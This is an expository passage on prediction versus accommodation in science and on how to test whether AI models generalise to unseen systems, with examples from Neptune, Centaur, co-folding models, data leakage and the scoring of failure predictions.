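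Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Suppose Penny sees only the five readings and correctly predicts the stretch for 6 kilograms, while Annie sees all six readings before she chooses a curve. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, because the fourth-degree curve would have made her prediction wrong by more than 9 centimetres. Annie's good fit is not evidence of this, since she could have got it with a straight line or with an even more complicated curve. Someone who knows only these histories should expect Penny's future predictions to be better.

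The evidence is indirect, and it becomes redundant if the observer can inspect the curves. If Penny and Annie have both drawn the same line, it will predict equally well whoever drew it. If their curves differ, the observer can compare them with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | best curve of that type) − k

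Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. In the spring example, leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the straight line scores −2.1 − 2 = −4.1 and the fourth-degree curve scores 0 − 5 = −5, so the line scores higher despite its poorer fit. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. For example, a person can reasonably measure a desk and then conclude that it is about 150 centimetres wide.

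Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, doubt that such formulas can replace prediction. Akaike's formula depends on assumptions that users cannot check with the formula. It also depends on how they count parameters. Someone could fix four of the five numbers in the fourth-degree curve in advance, declare that only one is adjustable, and get a much better score. For a broad theory such as Newtonian mechanics, it is not even clear what to count as a parameter.

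Neural networks make the counting even harder. Douglas and Magnus describe the philosopher Paul Churchland's example of a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, it can store each training example separately and then fail on new ones. But *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the more recent finding that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. So neither a large number of parameters nor a perfect fit to the training data is enough to show that a network has overfitted. Examiners have to test it on cases it was not fitted to.

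### Whether the order of events matters

Some philosophers deny that a theory's history affects how well supported it is. A theory implies the same things no matter when someone thought of it, so on this view its support depends only on its logical relation to the data and whatever else makes it plausible. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He suggested that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that the extra support comes from this reason. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

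Colin Howson showed that data can strongly support a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. This refutes the extreme view that such data provide no support.

An example from Patrick Maher shows why it can still be informative to know whether a prediction came before or after the evidence. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, records the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another writes down the same list of 100 outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust only the second person about toss 100, even though the lists are identical. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about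 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method, even if nobody can say what it is.

Marc Lange changed Maher's coin-toss example so that heads and tails strictly alternate. Now the person who watched the tosses seems nearly as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, it mattered that the prediction came before the tosses because this provided evidence that the list of results did not. Most philosophers now accept a view of this kind, called weak predictivism, which treats successful prediction as a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method or a lack of overfitting.

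Under weak predictivism, prediction matters more for AI than for most of science. Keynes's argument is persuasive when the judge can read the theory and assess all the reasons for it. Douglas and Magnus point out that working scientists can never do this fully. People who examine a neural network can usually do even less of it, because the network's account of the mechanism is implicit in billions of numbers, so a record of predictions may be the best evidence they have.

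*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that scientists who fit a hypothesis to existing data have less reason to fake the data than scientists whose prediction is at stake. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer measure the outcomes when an AI is tested.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's criterion explains why both sides have good examples. In her view, data support a hypothesis if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Predictions often provide severe tests, but some accommodations can too. If a teacher averages a class's exam scores and gets 540, that figure was bound to fit the scores. It is still well supported, because a correct calculation could not have produced a wrong average.

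Her criterion also identifies accommodations that deserve suspicion. In 1959, the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that looked for links between many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail-biting. If researchers check 100 unrelated pairs and accept any link that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, they should expect about five false discoveries. A researcher who then invents a theory to explain each of these has not tested the theories severely, because the search would probably have found some links even if every theory were false.

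A prediction made in advance can be just as undemanding. An AI that predicts that a pendulum clock will keep imperfect time in a warm room will be right, but so would almost anyone who guessed the same about any clock. A prediction that the clock will lose five seconds a day is much more likely to fail if the AI is wrong about pendulums. A matching control helps to measure this difference.

### Neptune and Vulcan

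The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice explained a planet's irregular motion by proposing another planet. In 1845 he began to study Uranus, which was straying further from its predicted path each year. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, describes how Le Verrier recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn and rejected several explanations, including a large moon and resistance from the ether. He regarded changing the law of gravitation as a last resort, so the remaining explanation was an unknown planet.

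Le Verrier needed a rough distance for the new planet to begin the calculation, and he took it from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no known cause (Krajnović, 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). The rule puts planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which gives 19.6 for Uranus (n = 6) and 38.8 for the next planet. He then worked out which orbit and mass would best account for the observed positions of Uranus. Including the new planet reduced the discrepancies to a few arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and he wrote that this should convince people that the theory was true.

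Up to this point he had only accommodated the data. The severe test came when he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory and asked him to look for the planet. In the letter, which *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) reproduces in English, he told Galle to expect a disc more than 3 arcseconds across. Galle and his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest searched on the night the letter arrived, 23 September 1846, and found an object missing from their star chart, less than a degree from the predicted position. If the planet's position along the zodiac had been unrelated to the prediction, the chance of its being that close was about 1 in 200.

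Le Verrier was much less accurate about the orbit and the mass:

| | Le Verrier's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the Sun at discovery | 326° 32′ | 327° 24′ |
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
| Length of year (Earth years) | 217.4 | 164.8 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circular orbit) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (as a share of the Sun's) | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

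Le Verrier had also stated that the planet's average distance from the Sun had to be between 35.04 and 37.90 astronomical units, which was wrong. The American astronomer Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". Le Verrier replied that the data had fixed the planet's direction much more firmly than its distance. If he placed the planet too far away, giving it too much mass could produce the same effect on Uranus, but nothing could have compensated for an error in direction. The elongated orbit he calculated also happened to run fairly close to Neptune's real one in those years.

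This answers most of Peirce's objection. The discovery strongly supported Newton's law of gravitation and the claim that an unseen body was pulling on Uranus from that direction, but not the rest of the predicted orbit or the Titius–Bode rule, which Neptune breaks.

In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. He had 21 observations of the planet crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848. He calculated that the pull of the other planets should make Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, advance by 526.7 arcseconds a century. When he added another 38, his theory matched the observed times of all the crossings to within a second. If Venus were one tenth heavier, it would produce the extra advance, but it would also change the tilt of the Earth's axis at the wrong rate. He therefore proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, or a group of smaller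 bodies.

Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, soon reported that he had seen a dark body cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced, questioned him, and was impressed. Astronomers looked for the planet Vulcan but never found it. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) gives its expected mass as about 1/17 of Mercury's and its expected distance from the Sun as 0.14 of the Earth's.

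Le Verrier's fit was as impressive for Mercury as for Uranus, so no one could have told from the quality of the fit which of his two proposed planets was real. The failed search showed that something in his account of Mercury was wrong, but it did not show what, as Duhem would have expected.

Two later explanations of Mercury's drift illustrate the difference between accommodation and use-novelty. The modern figure for the drift is 43 arcseconds a century. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) describes how the astronomer Asaph Hall found that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the drift. Einstein's theory gives 42.98 arcseconds with no number to adjust. The two are about equally accurate for Mercury, but Hall's law adds roughly 0.1 arcseconds to every orbit of every planet, or about 10 a century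 for the Earth, while Einstein's theory gives about 4. Laskar reports that modern measurements of the planets' perihelia agree with Einstein's theory to within a few parts in 100,000, so the exponent Hall fitted to Mercury fails on the other planets.

### Predicting results without stating an account

Le Verrier could show how he had derived his predictions, but language models can predict the results of experiments without giving any derivation. Luo and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a test called BrainBench, in which the task is to pick the real summary of a study from two versions. They took the real summaries from studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The altered versions kept the same background and methods but gave different, still plausible, results. Experts wrote 200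 of the altered versions, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

For each pair, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each version and counted the more probable one as its answer, so the models did not have to explain their choices. The models averaged 81.4% correct and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth of human answers from people with the most expertise on the item were right only 66.2% of the time. Further training of a small model, Mistral-7B, on neuroscience papers raised its score from about 83% to 86%.

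Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had seen the summaries before. A model tends to assign memorised text a far higher probability than the text's complexity would suggest, and they found no sign of this. The models also did no better on studies from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated before the models' training ended. The researchers then removed the background and methods, leaving only the sentences with the results. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models were not just noticing that the altered sentences read oddly.

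These checks make copying an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out instance matching. Most neuroscience studies resemble earlier ones, and a model trained on thousands of papers may know how such experiments usually turn out. Bradley Love, the project's senior researcher, suggested that the results show how much of science follows existing patterns. Luo, Ramscar and Love later trained models on neuroscience papers with the text reversed. These models did as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text, and both beat the experts. The researchers concluded that such networks can extract predictive patterns from any sufficiently structured input, and warned against inferring that the networks work as people do.

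In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on AI research. Their system predicted which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. It combined a search for relevant papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. On 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, it was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%. It was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen. This is better evidence against leakage than BrainBench provides, but it still does not show how well the system understands why one idea works better than another.

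*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that accurate prediction does not make a model a scientist, because people usually choose the question, the data and the measure of success. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) similarly distinguishes predicting observations from discovering the mechanisms that produce them. One of its examples is a group of models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Researchers who examined the models' internal workings found that these reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which others. In another study, such models predicted the effects of altering a gene's activity no better than much simpler methods did.

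## What makes a system unseen

An unseen system may still be very similar to the systems the predictor learned from. A pendulum clock that left the factory this morning is unseen, but anyone with records of a thousand identical clocks can predict its faults by looking up what went wrong with the others. To interpret a correct prediction about a system, an examiner therefore needs to know how different it was from the systems the predictor learned from, as well as whether the predictor already had any information about it.

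### Degrees of novelty

The table gives four degrees of novelty for someone who has learned about pendulums from a few clocks in living rooms.

| Degree of novelty | Example | What a correct prediction helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | One of the same clocks, on a day nobody recorded | A stored list of answers |
| Altered instance | The same clock, with the question reworded or the rod a tenth shorter | Reliance on familiar wording, or repetition of the familiar answer |
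| New system of the same kind | Another maker's clock, with a brass rod | Peculiarities of the source clocks |
| Different kind of system with the same mechanism | A load hanging from a crane | Rules that hold only for clocks |

A pendulum clock gains about 78 minutes a day if its rod is shortened by a tenth, because each swing takes √0.9, or about 95%, of the usual time. The same formula applies to a load hanging from a crane, though a crane looks nothing like a clock. A load on a nine-metre cable takes about six seconds to swing out and back. If the operator moves the crane back and forth in that rhythm, the load will swing further each time, a failure that appears in no record of clocks.

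How new a system is depends on what the predictor has already encountered. A crane is a different kind of system for someone who knows only clocks, but a language model may have read accident reports about cranes. It also depends on what counts as the system. For the networks for detecting collapsed lungs, a second collection of X-rays was a new system of the same kind. The same is true of a new project for a software flaw detector and an unfamiliar game for a game-playing program.

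An altered instance can be harder to predict than a completely new one, even though it is less novel, because the familiar case suggests an answer that is now wrong.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on new questions and altered versions of them. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They made three variants of each by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture. The variants required the same reasoning as the original, though the answer could change. The final test had 136 families of four questions, and each model answered every question six times.

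The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times in a row. On this measure the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable, because sixteen independent answers that are each right 98% of the time will all be right only 72% of the time. The best models beat 72% because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

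When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family of four questions, it usually missed only one (in 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model). A model that lacked the necessary skill would tend to fail the related questions too. These models seem to have had the skill but not always applied it, which in Queloz and Beckmann's terms is a weakness of hold rather than depth.

About 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. For example, in the old riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, the boat carries only one of them at a time, so the job takes seven crossings. If the boat in a new version carries all three, one crossing is enough, and a solver who still describes seven has recalled the old puzzle instead of working out the new one. But 73% of the wrong answers came from a different problem,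 misreading images. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. People made mistakes too, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

### Centaur and human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts the choices people make in psychology experiments. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The human mind is the mechanism behind all these choices, so a good account of it should transfer from one experiment to another.

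Binz and colleagues scored each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. The table converts their average scores back into typical probabilities.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
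| The structure of the task | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The domain | 19% | 15% | none |

The new story used magic carpets in a task that Psych-101 includes only with spaceships. This is an altered instance, and Centaur's success shows that the model did not depend on the spaceships. The new structure was a game in which people repeatedly choose among three options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 has similar games with two options and with more than three, so this one was new but fell between familiar cases.

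Centaur did better than Llama in the new domain, logical reasoning, but the questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If these questions also had five, giving each answer a probability of 20% would have scored slightly better than Centaur.

A model could also get such scores by predicting from past choices, without understanding the mind. If a participant has pressed J four times in a row, another J is a good guess, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the specialised models even when it had only the record of past choices and no description of the task. On other tasks, it underperformed when they removed the record.

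Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, which appeared online in December 2025 and in a 2026 journal issue, went further. They took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

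Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

However, Centaur's predictions were significantly worse under all three conditions than with the original text. The instruction to output J is also an ambiguous test, because Centaur's task is to predict what a person did, and a record of the person often pressing other keys is good evidence that they were not following the instruction.

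For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the critique and had received no response by publication. The closest thing to a reply is in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which reports that fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks from a larger collection, Psych-201. This is further evidence of transfer, but it does not show what information Centaur uses.

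In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) investigated that question with smaller models that they trained on Centaur's data. In 27 experiments, they removed information step by step and measured how much of the models' advantage over chance remained. Without the instructions, 84% remained. When they also masked the content of what participants saw and the feedback participants got, so that "a big black triangle" might become "a shape", the predictions fell below chance. Part of this fall may be due to the masked text being unlike anything in the training data, but the result is strong evidence that these models used more than the sequence of choices.

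Oh and Gobet also found that transfer to new experiments was limited. All 14 of their fine-tuned models outperformed the best model without fine-tuning at predicting the behavior of new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in familiar kinds of experiment, and do not regard them as theories of cognition.

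Two other findings count against treating Centaur's scores as evidence of a human-like mechanism. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave general language models a description of the spaceship task's structure but no training on people's choices, and some predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The memory result is especially relevant because the points where human memory fails are evidence of how it works, and a good account should predict them. Binz himself told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind.

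### Proteins and genes

In biology, experimenters can often measure the right answer directly. Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of the protein and the position of the molecule together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally measured structures.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four of these models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended on 30 September 2021. They named the test Runs N' Poses and first circulated it in 2025. For each structure, they looked for the most similar one in the training data. They calculated similarity by multiplying the share of the pocket that the two structures have in common by how closely the two small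 molecules overlap in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matches and the overlap is 50%, the similarity is 40%. A prediction counted as correct if it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position and reproduced its contacts with the protein accurately.

All four models became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. Their successes at low similarity were mainly with common molecules that the training data shows attached to many different proteins. Each model predicted the pocket's shape well in at least 90% of the structures, but the models had difficulty placing a molecule in a way they had not seen before. A later model, Boltz-2, was trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, so more of the test cases resembled something it had seen, but it did not seem to do better on the rest.

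Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered familiar instances instead. They started with CDK2, a protein with a pocket that binds ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Positively charged parts of the pocket help to hold the negatively charged ATP. In one test, they replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed almost everything that holds ATP in place. All four co-folding models still put ATP where it had been. In another test, they filled the pocket with bulky rings that should have pushed ATP out. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it somewhat, while the other two models left it entirely inside the pocket, in some cases overlapping the protein's atoms.

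Three of the four models made the same mistake with a protein complex that, unlike CDK2 with ATP, was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets of 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. In more than half of the cases it had originally got right, AlphaFold 3 still put the molecule in the same place after the pocket was gone. Its confidence scores were of little use in spotting these errors. Among the predictions with a confidence above 80, 42% to 52% kept the original position, depending on the alteration.

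These expected answers come from physical reasoning, not laboratory measurements of the altered proteins. A co-folding model also has to place the molecule somewhere and cannot output that it does not bind, but it could have placed the molecule elsewhere or reported low confidence. A model that relied on the attraction between charges would have changed its output when the charges disappeared, so the results are good evidence that these models often relied on the protein's overall resemblance to known proteins.

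By 2026 developers were routinely trying to fix this weakness. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company related to Google DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of generalisation to unfamiliar structures. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) still used the structures with 0–20% similarity in Runs N' Poses as its difficult subset. A better score on that subset would show progress with new systems, but not how a model responds when the pocket is gone.

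Models of gene activity have been tested against a simple baseline in a similar way. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions of how the other pairs would change the activity of the rest of the cell's genes. The baseline added the effects of the two single genes. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and the other raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts 1.5. None of the deep-learning models predicted the effects of the pairs more accurately than this baseline.

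The baseline cannot predict an interaction, in which the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Knowledge of the mechanism should help most with interactions, but the models detected them no better than a different baseline that predicted no change. For single genes missing from the training data, no model consistently made better predictions than the average effect of the genes in that data.

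Part of the disagreement since then has been about scoring. Most genes hardly respond to any one alteration, so a prediction close to the average can score well while missing the few changes that matter. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that, on better-calibrated measures, deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines such as that average. Beating these is a lower standard than beating the additive baseline, which uses information about both genes. In 2026, Posner and colleagues still cited the models' failure to beat simpler methods.

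### When a finding carries over

Even a correct account of one system may not apply to another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out mathematical conditions for transferring a causal finding, and explained them in *External Validity* (2014). In the simplest case they discuss, the source and target populations differ only in how common some feature z is, such as age:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

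P refers to the source population and P\* to the target. The expression do(x) means that someone sets x, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The sum runs over all values of z. The formula weights the effect measured in each group of the source population by that group's share of the target population.

Suppose engineers at one factory run all their pumps at high speed for a year, and 5% of the new pumps and 30% of the old pumps fail. Since 80% of the pumps are new, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. At a second factory, only 30% of the pumps are new. If new and old pumps fail at the same rates there, running them all at high speed for a year would make 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5% of them fail. Using the first factory's overall rate of 10% would predict fewer than half of those failures.

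The formula works only if pumps of the same age respond to high speed in the same way at both factories. Suppose the second factory pumps seawater, which corrodes its old pumps so badly that 60% of them would fail. The true rate would then be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 60% = 43.5%, almost twice the prediction. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a causal diagram that marks where the two populations may differ. From the diagram they can work out whether the finding carries over unchanged, needs this or another formula, or cannot be transferred without new experiments on the target. Drawing the diagram requires knowledge that statistics from the first factory alone cannot supply, such as that age and seawater affect pumps and the colour of the paint does not. An account of the mechanism provides this kind of knowledge.

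But knowing that the mechanism is the same in the target may require studying the target so closely that nothing is left to infer. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). For example, the engineers could run the second factory's old pumps at high speed to see how they respond, but then they would not need a prediction.

Steel's solution is to compare only the steps of the mechanism at which the two systems are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To learn whether people resemble rats or mice, researchers can compare how human, rat and mouse livers process the poison, without testing whether it causes cancer in people. This works only if the researchers know enough about the mechanism to choose the right steps. Critics such as Jeremy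 Howick object that such knowledge is often incomplete in medicine.

Runs N' Poses has a similar problem because its measure of similarity uses the molecule's true position in the pocket, which the co-folding model is supposed to predict. Researchers can show that accuracy falls as similarity falls, but a chemist with a new molecule cannot calculate its similarity in advance to decide whether to trust the prediction.

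This circularity is less of a problem for an examiner than for a user. An examiner can measure what the unseen system does after the AI makes its prediction, so the examiner does not need to know beforehand that the system is similar enough. A user who relies on the AI for an untested system has to assume that it resembles the systems in the examination.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the predictor before the test. This can be as simple as a model training on a web page that contains the answers, but it also happens when researchers have tried to keep the training and test data apart.

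Dates are one source of error. Laboratories often deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank months before the archive releases it. A developer who selects training data by deposit date can therefore include structures that an examiner using release dates treats as new. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 cases from Runs N' Poses because they were deposited on or before 30 September 2021 but released after that date. That is more than a fifth of the number in the original test. If a fifth of a test's cases had leaked, a model that got all of them right and 40% of the rest would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%.

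Even when every date is correct, near-copies in the training data can reveal the answer. Developers often treat a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any protein in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs below that threshold that belonged to the same family and held small molecules in the same way. A common threshold for similarity between the small molecules also missed near-copies. An examiner has to measure whichever kinds of similarity would let an AI succeed by matching alone, and identifying them again takes some knowledge of the mechanism.

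A test can also leak gradually as developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Developers can still learn something about the private questions through repeated scoring, though much less than they would from publication. The safest questions are ones whose answers do not exist yet, like the unpublished research ideas in Wen and colleagues' test.

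### Models trained only on old texts

Another way to prevent leakage is to train a model from the start only on texts written before a certain date, so that everything discovered later is unseen. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

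The drift in Mercury's orbit would be weak evidence in such a test, because the model could adjust a theory to fit it, as Asaph Hall did. The bending of starlight by the Sun would be much stronger evidence. In 1911 Einstein published a calculation that light passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity gives 1.75, and observations during the eclipse of 1919 supported the larger figure. A model that copied the best answer in its training data would give 0.83, so a derivation of 1.75 would be hard to explain as copying.

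Several groups have built date-limited models, mostly for other purposes. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and their colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. They intended it for historians studying how people of the time wrote and thought. Hayk Grigorian, a student, trained a small model on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, used the method to measure leakage. They trained a series of models, each on text up to a later date than the last, and used them to predict the next day's share prices from financial news. An ordinary language model might do well at this because its training data includes what happened next. The date-limited models did about as well as a much larger ordinary one, so leakage probably made little difference on that task.

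A failure to derive general relativity would be harder to interpret. Ranke-4B has four billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading models train on trillions. Far less text survives from before 1911 than exists today, so a date-limited model may fail because it is weaker in general. This could happen even if the same method, given more data, could produce a model that derives the theory.

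A success would need checking too. Scanned books are often misdated, and later editions may contain modern introductions or notes. Fine-tuning on conversations written by a current chatbot could also bring in later knowledge. The examiners know the answer and could hint at it in their questions. If they ask the model to consider a man in a falling lift and then to think about the geometry of space, they will have given it two of Einstein's main ideas.

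## Why the test asks about failures, and how to score the answers

People with different ideas of how a thing works usually agree about what it normally does, but they tend to disagree about when it will stop working. Questions about failure therefore reveal more about how they think it works than questions about normal operation do.

Suction pumps are an example. A suction pump removes air from the top of a pipe, and water rises from below. Many scholars once explained this by saying that nature abhors a vacuum, so water rises to fill the space. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli proposed instead that the weight of the atmosphere pushes the water up. Both accounts imply that a pump will work over a short lift. But if the atmosphere does the pushing, it can support only a limited height of water:

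h = (P − Pᵥ) / (ρg)

Here P is the air pressure, Pᵥ is the pressure of the water vapour that collects above the water, ρ is the water's density and g is the strength of gravity. For cold water at sea level, h is about 10 metres. Galileo had already reported in 1638 that suction pumps fail above about that height, and a defender of the older account could explain this by saying that nature's abhorrence of a vacuum has a limit.

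The formula also implies failures that this patched account does not. At an altitude of 3,000 metres, where air pressure is 30% lower, the limit is about 7 metres. For water at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level, it is less than 6. Someone who had only learned that pumps fail above 10 metres would expect a pump to lift water 8 metres in both cases. They might also expect a pump at the bottom of a 30-metre well to fail, but the limit does not apply there because the pump pushes the water from below.

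A good account also includes the conditions under which it stops applying. The formula assumes an airtight pipe, for example, so someone who understands it knows to check for leaks before relying on it.

Rival accounts of a neural network can agree on ordinary cases too, as two rules for checking brackets may agree on all the training data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish word *el*. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and the training data can't show which, but sentences about female doctors or male nurses could. Lee and colleagues argue that explanations of models should predict problems like this before they appear.

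Finding rare failures by asking random questions takes many questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose testing understanding with randomly chosen questions, but they acknowledge that it takes many of them to show that ridiculous answers are very unlikely. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are ridiculous, an examiner needs about 3,000 answers in a row without a ridiculous one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also suggest asking for explanations, because a good explanation implies answers to many similar questions. An account that implies where failures will occur has a similar advantage, because the examiner can test those cases directly.

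### What counts as a prediction

"Pumps may have trouble in the mountains" is too vague to score. A scorable failure prediction specifies, before anyone has observed the result:

- which system it is about
- the conditions
- what will go wrong
- which systems, under which conditions, will keep working.

For example, an AI might predict that a pump at a mine 3,000 metres up will run normally but deliver no cold water over a lift of 8 metres, and that the same pump will work over 6 metres. If the motor burns out instead, the prediction has not come true, even though the pump has failed.

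The AI must also predict which systems will keep working, because failures may be common. If 16 of 20 pumps fail, someone who says "everything fails" is right about 80% of them and misses no failures, without knowing anything about pumps. Suppose an AI predicts that nine of the pumps will work, including all four that do. It is right about only 15 of the 20, or 75%, but its predictions are better evidence of understanding, because a random choice of nine pumps would include all four working ones less than 3% of the time.

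The base rate, the share of systems that fail, can also mislead when it differs between groups. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) discusses this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A program that predicts their failures can get a high AUC, the ranking measure used for the chest X-ray networks, just by learning which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks 100 times each and fails 90 times at one and 10 times at the other. A predictor that uses only the task's identity gets an AUC of 0.90 across all 200 attempts. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, so it could not help anyone decide which attempts at the same task to interrupt.

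### Comparing an AI with chance and with a matching control

Suppose an AI has studied cold-water pumps near sea level and then predicts the behaviour of 20 unseen pumps, 8 of which fail. A matching control predicts each pump's behaviour from the known pumps most similar to it in design and height of lift. The AI and the control each predict 7 failures.

| | AI | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failures | 7 | 7 |
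| Predicted failures that occurred | 6 | 4 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 4 |
| Pumps predicted correctly, out of 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Chance of doing at least as well by picking 7 pumps at random | 0.4% | 25% |

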